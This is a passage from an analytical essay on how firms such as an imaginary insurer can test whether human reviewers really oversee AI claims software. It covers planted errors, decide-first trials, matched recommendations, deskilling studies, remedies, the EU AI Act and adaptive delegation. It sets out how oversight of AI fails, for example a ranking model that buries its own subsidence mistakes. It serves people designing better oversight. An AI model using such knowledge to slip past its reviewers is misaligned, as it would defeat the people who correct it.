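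Neither share shows which decisions AI leads. An insurer's software might draft every windscreen payment, so that AI leads most of the work by volume, while people still decide all the large claims. In another company, AI might lead only 5% of the work, but that 5% might be the pricing decisions. The board should ask for the share by money at stake as well as by number of tasks. It should also ask for separate figures for each rank of staff, because the chief executive makes too few decisions to move a firm-wide average.

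It should also ask what happened to the time that AI saved. In November OpenAI published a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how researchers spend their time and how the company's use of agents compares with its labour costs. An insurer could do the same with its timesheets. If software writes ten times as many drafts as it did a year ago and team leaders spend the same number of hours reading them, each draft gets a tenth of the attention it used to.

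## Testing whether the people who approve would catch a wrong recommendation

A team leader who gives each draft a tenth of her former attention may still catch the mistakes that matter, if the drafts are good and she knows where to look. Records don't show which recommendations were wrong, so the insurer has to test whether its reviewers would catch them. It can secretly give them recommendations it knows are wrong, ask them to decide before they see the software's answer, vary that answer between similar claims, or switch the software off for a while.

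### Planted errors

To run a planted-error test at the larger imaginary insurer, two claims experts from outside the department could write 60 fictitious claims. Each would come with a draft that no informed reviewer would accept, such as a payment for flood damage under a policy that excludes floods. If the experts added five a day for twelve working days, each team leader would see about one a day among some 200 genuine drafts. Preparing the files would take 60 hours, at an hour each.

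Suppose the team leaders catch 15 of the 60. The catch rate is 25%, and the usual margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60)*

or about 11 percentage points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 14% and 36%.

An informed reviewer would reject every planted error, so congruence (α) is zero for these drafts. The override rate is E(1 − α), so the catch rate on these drafts estimates E, the reviewer's chance of working out a claim for herself. If she catches 25% of planted errors and changes 1% of real recommendations, an informed reviewer would disagree with 0.01/0.25, or 4%, of the real ones. She misses about three quarters of those.

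| Share of real errors that reviewers catch | Disagreements per 1,000 claims | Let through per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 28 | 18 |
| 25% | 40 | 30 |
| 14% | 71 | 61 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 |

The bottom row is outside the margin of error, but it could still be correct if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. If team leaders catch 25% of the planted errors but only 10% of the real ones, they let through 90 bad decisions a day, while the estimate from the test would be 30. Invented errors are probably cruder than the software's own. It is better to reuse real errors found through complaints, with the names and dates changed, although these may also be easier to spot than most, since someone noticed them.

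The estimate will also be too high if team leaders know when the test is running, because they will read more carefully until it ends. The insurer can instead plant a few errors throughout the year, so that staff know any draft might contain one but not which drafts do. This also produces a larger sample. Reducing the margin of error to five points takes about 290 planted errors, or 58 working days at five a day. A single team leader sees only twelve in the original test, which gives a margin of about 25 points, far too wide to justify ranking or disciplining anyone.

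The insurer should also count how often reviewers reject good recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, but two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They caught only about ten of the 25 wrong recommendations in every 100.

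### False bombs at airports

Airports have run planted-error tests for years because screeners rarely see a real bomb. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she spotted it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

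*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, 34% had a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with a bag. Screeners may therefore have caught some of the threats by noticing that the images looked fake.

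Investigators who carry real objects through checkpoints get very different results. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US teams had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests, and officials confirmed the figure, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Fortune (2017), citing an ABC source, reported that the failure rate was still around 80% two years later.

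The gap doesn't measure how much the false images overstate screeners' performance, because the investigators were trying to get past the whole checkpoint. In one test, staff stopped an agent after a metal detector went off but missed the fake explosive taped to his back. A test of X-ray images could not have caught that mistake. An insurer can also test either one step or the whole process. It can put false claims in the approval queue to test the team leaders, or it can have a tester pose as a customer, which also shows whether the chatbot turns people away before they can file a claim.

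It matters who runs the test. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US passengers, also ran its own covert tests with role players. In *Aviation Security*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, Grover (2016) told senators that an independent contractor had got different results, so the TSA's tests had probably overstated screeners' performance. Some airports had also failed to report test data that the TSA required. A claims department that tests itself would have similar reasons to be lenient.

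Planting errors also changes the reviewers. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried to counter this by adding trials with known targets and immediate feedback. Students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. When all the added targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials, but no better at finding the other one. An insurer that plants flood claims may well make its team leaders better at catching wrong flood payments, but it shouldn't assume that they have also become better at catching wrong subsidence payments.

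### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The insurer can also give reviewers a random sample of real files without the software's draft, record their decisions, and only then show them the recommendation. It can analyse the answers using the method in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which looks only at cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's, because someone who already agreed can't be said to have followed it. The method calculates how often people switched to the AI's answer, separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls switching to a wrong answer over-reliance and refusing a right one under-reliance.

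For 200 claims at ten minutes each, this takes 33 hours, or about one day for each of the five team leaders. If they disagree with the software on eight claims, or 4%, that matches the estimate from the planted errors. If they disagree on 20, or 10%, but change only 1% in their ordinary work, they normally catch about one real error in ten, and the planted errors were too easy. These figures are rough, since with eight disagreements the true share could be from about 1% to 7%, but the comparison is a useful check on the planted-error test.

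A reviewer who decides first has to read the file and knows that somebody will look at her answer, so the test measures what she can do rather than what she usually does. She may also defend her first decision, so she will probably switch to the software's answer less often than on a normal day.

People disagree with one another, so some of the disagreement will have nothing to do with the software. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had law students recheck 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor. Even with training and written guidelines, two students checking the same case disagreed about the date of the last payment 12% of the time, so the researchers used the majority view of three people. At 14.1 minutes per person per case, that comes to about 133 hours. The court's own attorneys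 have an average of four minutes per case. The recheck found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment. No AI had been involved in those decisions, so a board shouldn't assume that unaided reviewers would have caught everything.

### Different recommendations for matched cases

Planted errors have to be clearly wrong, so the insurer learns little from them about claims on which reasonable people differ, such as those that depend on what counts as a "reasonable" repair cost. For these, the insurer can write two versions of the same fictitious claim, with different names and streets, and toss a coin to decide which version gets a recommendation to pay and which gets a recommendation to reject. A different team leader handles each version.

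Suppose there are 40 such pairs. Team leaders pay 36 of the claims that the software recommends paying (90%) and 12 of those that it recommends rejecting (30%). The recommendation has shifted the payment rate by 60 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. If it had no influence, the two rates would be about the same. The test works even if nobody knows the right answers. But a large shift doesn't prove carelessness, because a sensible reviewer may follow good advice in a close case. A shift in clear cases is more worrying.

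A third group that sees no recommendation shows how many reviewers would disagree with the software on their own. Suppose 70% of reviewers would pay a certain claim unaided, and 40% pay it when the software recommends rejection. Out of every 100 reviewers, the software could have changed 70 decisions and did change 30, so the acceptance rate is 30/70, or 43%. *Beyond AI advice* uses this calculation where nobody recorded a first decision.

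*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed the same six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six cases. Doctors with the unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average and the others scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors didn't lower scores on the three unaltered cases, the drop on the altered ones was about twice that. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. About 70% consulted ChatGPT during the trial, according to NEJM Clinician.

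### How well people catch wrong advice

Other experiments mostly show that people follow wrong advice too often. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors shown a wrong AI label answered incorrectly 66% of the time, and members of the public 75.5%. Some would have been wrong anyway, but a group without AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the 5-point gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

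The Los Angeles project is more encouraging. Worledge and colleagues tested 66 law students and gave some of them an AI assistant that checked each legal requirement and linked its answer to highlighted passages in the file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate than those without it and took 25.9% less time. The citations probably helped, because a student could check a date without searching through about 55 pages. But the students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the court would need to repeat the test at its normal pace.

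None of these figures should be applied to an insurer. Experiments often contain far more errors than a good system makes. The recommendations were wrong a quarter of the time in the used-car study and in half the cases for the affected doctors. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, a claims head who meets one bad draft in a hundred may do worse than the participants did. But she knows far more about claims than a member of the public knows about used cars. She has also used the software for years rather than an hour, so she may have learned where it fails or stopped checking its work.

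### Working without the system

The insurer also needs to know whether its reviewers could take the work back. It can switch the software off for some of their files and compare their decisions with those of an independent panel. Switching it off for every file would leave a backlog of 790 after one day, because the five team leaders can read only 210 of the day's 1,000 files. Having one team leader work unaided for a day would be much less disruptive and would provide 42 decisions to check. The insurer should record how well people did before the software arrived, because without that figure it can't tell whether they lost the skill or never had it.

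The best-known study of this kind concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. From late 2021, the centres had AI software that marked suspicious spots on the screen and switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on "off" days in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth (adenoma) or cancer fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648 (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

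Doctors may have become less attentive because they relied on the marks. But the study randomised dates only after the software arrived, so the before-and-after comparison could reflect other changes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The patients were different and the doctors were busier, and the study has no data on how long each inspection took. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

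One of the study's figures also suggests that something besides lost skill was involved. On days when the AI was on, doctors found growths in 25.3% of procedures, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. After adjustment, that difference could be due to chance. Even so, if the AI helped and only unaided skill had declined, one would expect the rate with AI to be higher than the rate before it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue in a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without AI. In response to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating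 and asked for better trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the two periods without AI. A few of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

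Both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. They also cite a Japanese study that found no decline in unaided detection over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, called that result a "reassuring signal", though doctors can improve for other reasons over three years. If the loss does fade, an insurer that tests reviewers on a single day without the software could underestimate how capable they would be after a month without it. None of these studies covers people who have spent years approving drafts, or new team leaders who never learned to judge files unaided because the junior posts had gone.

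### Keeping the tests away from real customers

No planted error may reach a real customer or patient. The safest method is to use fictitious people, as the trial in Pakistan did, and block the payment system from acting on their files. Somebody outside the claims department should keep a list of every planted case and check each day that none has led to a letter or payment. At the imaginary insurer, drafts take effect after two days if nobody acts, so the block must cover those automatic approvals too. Planted cases must also stay out of the monthly figures and any data the supplier uses to train the software.

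Attaching a false recommendation to a real claim is riskier, because the reviewer being tested may be the only safeguard. The insurer can use closed claims instead. In medicine, even a fictitious scan takes a doctor's time away from real patients, so a hospital should plant few of them.

Switching the system off affects real people, which was acceptable in the Polish study because colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine care. If the software is known to catch dangerous mistakes that people miss, the reviewers should instead practise on old files or in a simulation. Staff and their works council should know in advance that tests take place and what the company will do with the results. If someone can lose her job over a missed error, colleagues will warn one another about the tests.

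### Why a reviewer lets an error through

A catch rate of 25% can have three different causes: reviewers may not have looked, may have looked but been unable to tell, or may have known and not felt free to refuse. The insurer can separate them by combining the log with confidential interviews soon after each planted error. The 60 errors might divide like this:

| What happened | Planted errors | Evidence |
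|---|---|---|
| The reviewer didn't read the file | 30 | The log shows that she never opened it, or closed it within seconds |
| She read it and saw nothing wrong | 10 | She also gets a similar file wrong when she decides first |
| She saw the error and approved it anyway | 5 | She says so in confidence |
| She rejected the recommendation | 15 | The log shows the rejection |

Reviewers read half the files properly, recognised the error in two thirds of those, and acted on three quarters of the errors they recognised, so they acted on 25% of all the errors. Extra time could help with the 30 files they didn't read properly, but it would do little for the ten errors they couldn't recognise and nothing for the five they recognised but were afraid to reject.

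Becker and colleagues used an eye tracker to distinguish targets that students never looked at from targets they looked at but didn't recognise. After the researchers added known targets, students failed to look at the real target in 12.5% of trials, down from 17.8%. The share of targets that students looked at without recognising didn't change significantly. Planting errors may therefore make reviewers search more thoroughly without making them better at recognising the errors they see.

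Mishra and colleagues tried to help people judge the advice by showing some of them two price assessments, one based on a car's photographs and the other on its specifications. People followed the advice more often when the two agreed, although agreement didn't make it more likely to be right. Disagreement didn't change their decisions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had more success in a fact-checking experiment by showing people the evidence the AI had found without its verdict. This helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

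Experiments reveal much less about people who recognise an error and approve it anyway, because most participants don't risk annoying a boss by rejecting it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes, and a person can doubt an answer and still go along with it. A team leader might do so because she has to justify each rejection in writing, or because her manager counts how many claims she clears. She may not admit this to her employer, so the works council or an outside researcher should do the interviews and give the company only the totals.

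## Choosing a remedy when the power to decide has moved

In the planted-error test at the larger insurer, the team leaders read half the files properly, recognised two thirds of the errors in those, and acted on three quarters of the errors they recognised, so they caught 25% of all the errors. Most remedies change only one of these shares. If the team leaders read every file properly, the catch rate would rise to 50%. If they instead recognised every error in the files they read, it would rise to 37.5%, and if they acted on every error they recognised, to 33%. This insurer should probably start with reading, although that is the most expensive share to raise. Another company with a 25% catch rate might have reviewers who read every file but are afraid to reject any, and hiring more of them would achieve little.

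### Paying for more reading

At ten minutes a file, the five team leaders can read 210 of the day's 1,000 claims. The insurer would need 24 reviewers to read them all. Alternatively, it can choose more carefully which files people read. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that a reviewer costs £60,000 a year. Suppose also that the insurer can rank files by risk moderately well, so that the riskiest 32 contain 8 of the errors and the riskiest 160 contain 24. If reviewers catch every error in the files they read, the choices compare like this:

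| Arrangement | Files read per day | Errors caught per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers, files chosen at random | 210 | 8 | £300,000 |
| One reviewer, riskiest 32 files and 10 at random | 42 | 8 | £60,000 |
| Five reviewers, riskiest 160 files and 50 at random | 210 | 25 | £300,000 |
| 24 reviewers, every file | 1,000 | 40 | £1,440,000 |

With the ranking, one reviewer catches as many errors as five who choose at random. Over 250 working days, going from one such reviewer to five costs about £58 for each extra error caught, and going from five to 24 costs about £300. The insurer has to compare these figures with the cost of an error, including the cost to the customer, because its own accounts show a gain if the software underpays someone by £2,000 and she never complains.

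All this depends on the ranking. If the software that drafts the recommendations also ranks them, it may put its subsidence mistakes at the bottom because it doesn't rate them as difficult. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, although it covered only one model and one task and didn't test any reviewers. The random files show what the ranking misses, but ten a day is a small sample. After a month, the single reviewer would have read about 210 of them and found perhaps seven errors, which gives an error rate of 3.3%, plus or minus 2.4 percentage points.

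*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for the US food-assistance programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 reached it if ordinary review also continued. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review made the result less dependent on the AI because it could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged.

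Under sampling, nobody reads the other 790 claims, so the team leaders should stop signing them. Sampling may also fail the legal tests for significant decisions, since occasional spot checks are not enough under the ICO's draft. The insurer could have the five team leaders read every claim the software recommends rejecting, but only a sample of payments. If the software recommends 150 rejections a day, they would still have time to read 60 payments.

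### Practice, information and permission to refuse

A reviewer who can't see what is wrong with a file she reads needs practice at judging claims herself, but the software has taken over that work, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) observes. The insurer could hide the software's draft for four of each team leader's files every day. Reading a file properly takes her ten minutes either way, so the practice would add little work, and it would give the company a steady record of how often she disagrees with the software.

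She may also need information that doesn't come from the software's summary. In the Los Angeles court study, Worledge and colleagues found that an assistant that linked its answers to passages in the file helped with some checks much more than others. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment, both facts that someone can look up. A link is less useful if the file is wrong, and then the reviewer has to telephone the claimant or send somebody to look at the roof. The insurer could allow each team leader a few such checks a week without asking her to justify them.

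General training in AI seems a weaker remedy, since the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still scored lower when the advice contained errors.

Reviewers who recognise an error and approve it anyway need a safe way to refuse. The insurer can provide much of this at little expense. It can stop counting how many claims each reviewer clears, and ask for a sentence of explanation for approvals as well as rejections. It can also end the rule that drafts take effect after two days if nobody acts, though it would then have to decide openly which claims can go ahead unread.

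Stopping the software is harder. If the only stop button halts all 1,000 claims, a team leader who presses it creates a backlog of 790 by the evening, so she will need to be very sure before she does. She should be able to hold one type of claim, such as subsidence, while someone outside her chain of command investigates within a day. Some of these stops will be mistaken and will annoy customers. If the company punishes the first mistaken stop, team leaders will probably not stop claims again, even when they have good reason to.

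### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these remedies assume that people can oversee the software if the company gives them the right conditions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that they mostly can't, and that rules requiring human oversight can cause harm. A government agency that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone may adopt it because an official will check each result. If the official can't do that, the rule has made the algorithm look legitimate without making it safer. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the frontline worker who approved the result.

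Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how participants judged criminal defendants before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites later research suggesting that a human check makes people more willing to use AI but may make the decisions less accurate, the combination Green worries about.

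Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. An insurance company has no voters, but its board could require the same evidence before buying an algorithm and show it to the works council.

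*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if she has enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A team leader who is too tired to concentrate fails the third condition, and one who mainly wants to clear her queue fails the fourth. A company can use these conditions to find what to fix, but they don't show that many companies can afford to meet all four.

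Another reply is that the evidence is limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the empirical research uses controlled and mostly artificial checking tasks, so we know less about experienced people at work. They could do better or worse than the participants in experiments.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) sides with Green and cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the person and gained accuracy where it was not. *Humanwashing* infers that better models may lead to worse outcomes, which goes too far because the loss is relative to what the AI would have achieved alone. A very good system with a mediocre reviewer may still beat a worse system with the same reviewer. The finding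 does suggest that having a person check every claim can reduce accuracy as well as cost money.

Green seems right to demand evidence, even if he turns out to be too pessimistic. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a method for evaluating AI agents that fits this demand. Evaluators measure the reviewers' success rate or state it as an assumption, and they report the reliability, amount of oversight and operating cost of the people and the AI together.

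### Keeping some frontline posts

The insurer can also change what it automates. Suppose it keeps six of its fifty claims handlers, at £35,000 each, and gives them a random 120 claims a day to settle without the software. The company can then compare their decisions with the software's. The handlers also still talk to claimants and can object to a new rule. When a team leader retires, the company can promote somebody who has judged claims unaided, provided the experienced staff spend time teaching the handlers.

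This costs £210,000 a year, or 84p for each of the insurer's 250,000 claims. Keeping all fifty posts would cost £7 a claim. A competitor that keeps none could undercut the insurer by either amount, but customers are much less likely to switch over 84p than over £7. Competition is therefore a better argument against keeping all fifty posts than against keeping a few. The next round of savings is probably a greater threat to the six posts, because their benefit is hard to see in a good year.

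Random assignment may also harm customers. If handlers get 6% of claims wrong and the software gets 4% wrong, it produces about 600 extra mistakes a year, affecting people who didn't volunteer. The insurer could have a team leader compare the handler's answer with the software's before the customer receives a letter, or give handlers only the types of claim on which they do at least as well as the software. The second option is better for customers, but it leaves the company with no comparison and no trainees for the other types. If the software becomes far better at every type of claim, the insurer will find it difficult to justify using live claims for training and may have to use closed files instead.

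Completely reversing the order, so that managers' jobs are automated first, would be a poor remedy. At Birch, more people could see what had happened, but the software took over the difficult claims sooner.

### Automating a decision openly

The insurer may do better to remove the reviewer from some decisions, such as windscreen payments, which are small, frequent and easy to correct. It could announce that software settles these claims, tell customers how to reach a person, and name the claims director as responsible for the results. Team leaders would then have more time for subsidence claims, and customers would no longer receive letters implying that somebody had considered their claim.

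The claims director must be able to influence the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons. It requires that what a system does can be traced to a human who understood the system and could influence it. A manager whom the company names as responsible, but who can neither understand nor change the system, doesn't meet this condition. The director would need the authority to change the software's settings and switch it off, a regular sample of its decisions to review, and a budget for returning the work to people.

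That budget matters because open delegation can be as hard to reverse as hidden delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An insurer that announces its automation and then dismisses everyone who understands windscreen claims has been open with its customers but has lost the replacement option.

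Companies also have a reason not to disclose that their decisions are fully automated, since the GDPR gives customers stronger rights against such decisions. Regulators can weaken that reason by asking competitors with nominal reviewers for evidence of what those reviewers contribute.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text for suppliers. They must design a system so that the people who oversee it can

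- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of firms that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using such a system at work. A works council can use that notice to ask who will review the output and for how long.

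These duties help more when reviewers can't judge the system's output or are afraid to reject it than when they don't look at it. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires a firm to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Six months of logs may also be too short a record to show that reviewers are gradually reading less. The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough.

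The duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amended the Act to delay them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, the start is 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Both dates apply to suppliers and users (Data Protection Report, 2026). The amendment also softened a duty that already applied. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

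The rules generally apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to the provision reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An insurer that installs software in 2027 might therefore not be covered for some time.

The claims software might fall outside the high-risk rules anyway. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, for which firms must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and describe their human oversight. It doesn't obviously cover a claim for a burst pipe. IAPP says software that routes insurance claims needs proper classification, and advises firms to keep an approved note of why a system is or isn't high-risk. Annex III also lists recruitment software, so an insurer could have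 duties under this part of the Act for its hiring tool but not for its claims software.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Matthew Dixon gives a formula for the continual adjustment mentioned earlier. The company needs a reference recommendation that doesn't come from the AI, and it then acts on a weighted average:

*action = w × AI's recommendation + (1 − w) × reference recommendation*

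If the AI would pay £1,200, a handler would pay £800 and the weight on the AI's figure, w, is 0.75, the insurer pays £1,100. The weight depends on the insurer's estimate of the conditions it faces. The insurer updates that estimate with each new piece of evidence. The weight falls when the estimate is uncertain or changes abruptly, or when the likely conditions would make a mistake expensive. The AI's stated confidence alone doesn't raise the weight.

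Dixon tested the method on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. The average annual returns show what caution costs:

| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Adjustment did 8.1 points better than the AI alone when the AI failed, and 2.8 points worse when the AI was perfect. In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, Dixon's method scored best for three of four kinds of AI. But the score penalised giving the AI authority in risky conditions, which is much of what the method was designed to avoid. On risk-adjusted returns, its average rank only matched that of a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

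Dixon also replayed real market data with stored AI outputs. As he restored the AI's evidence from a degraded version to the original, the method raised the AI's weight from 26% to 76%, as intended. However, the investments did worse, and their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. He has not tried the method in a working organisation and says future work should use AI systems in continuous operation.

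An insurer would have further difficulties. It can't half-reject a claim, so w would have to become something like the share of each claim type that is decided without a person reading the claim. An investor also learns every day what the market did, whereas a wrongly rejected customer may never write in, so the insurer would have to gather evidence from random samples and planted errors. The insurer could lower w only while it still had somebody to supply the other recommendation, which is another reason to keep the six handlers.
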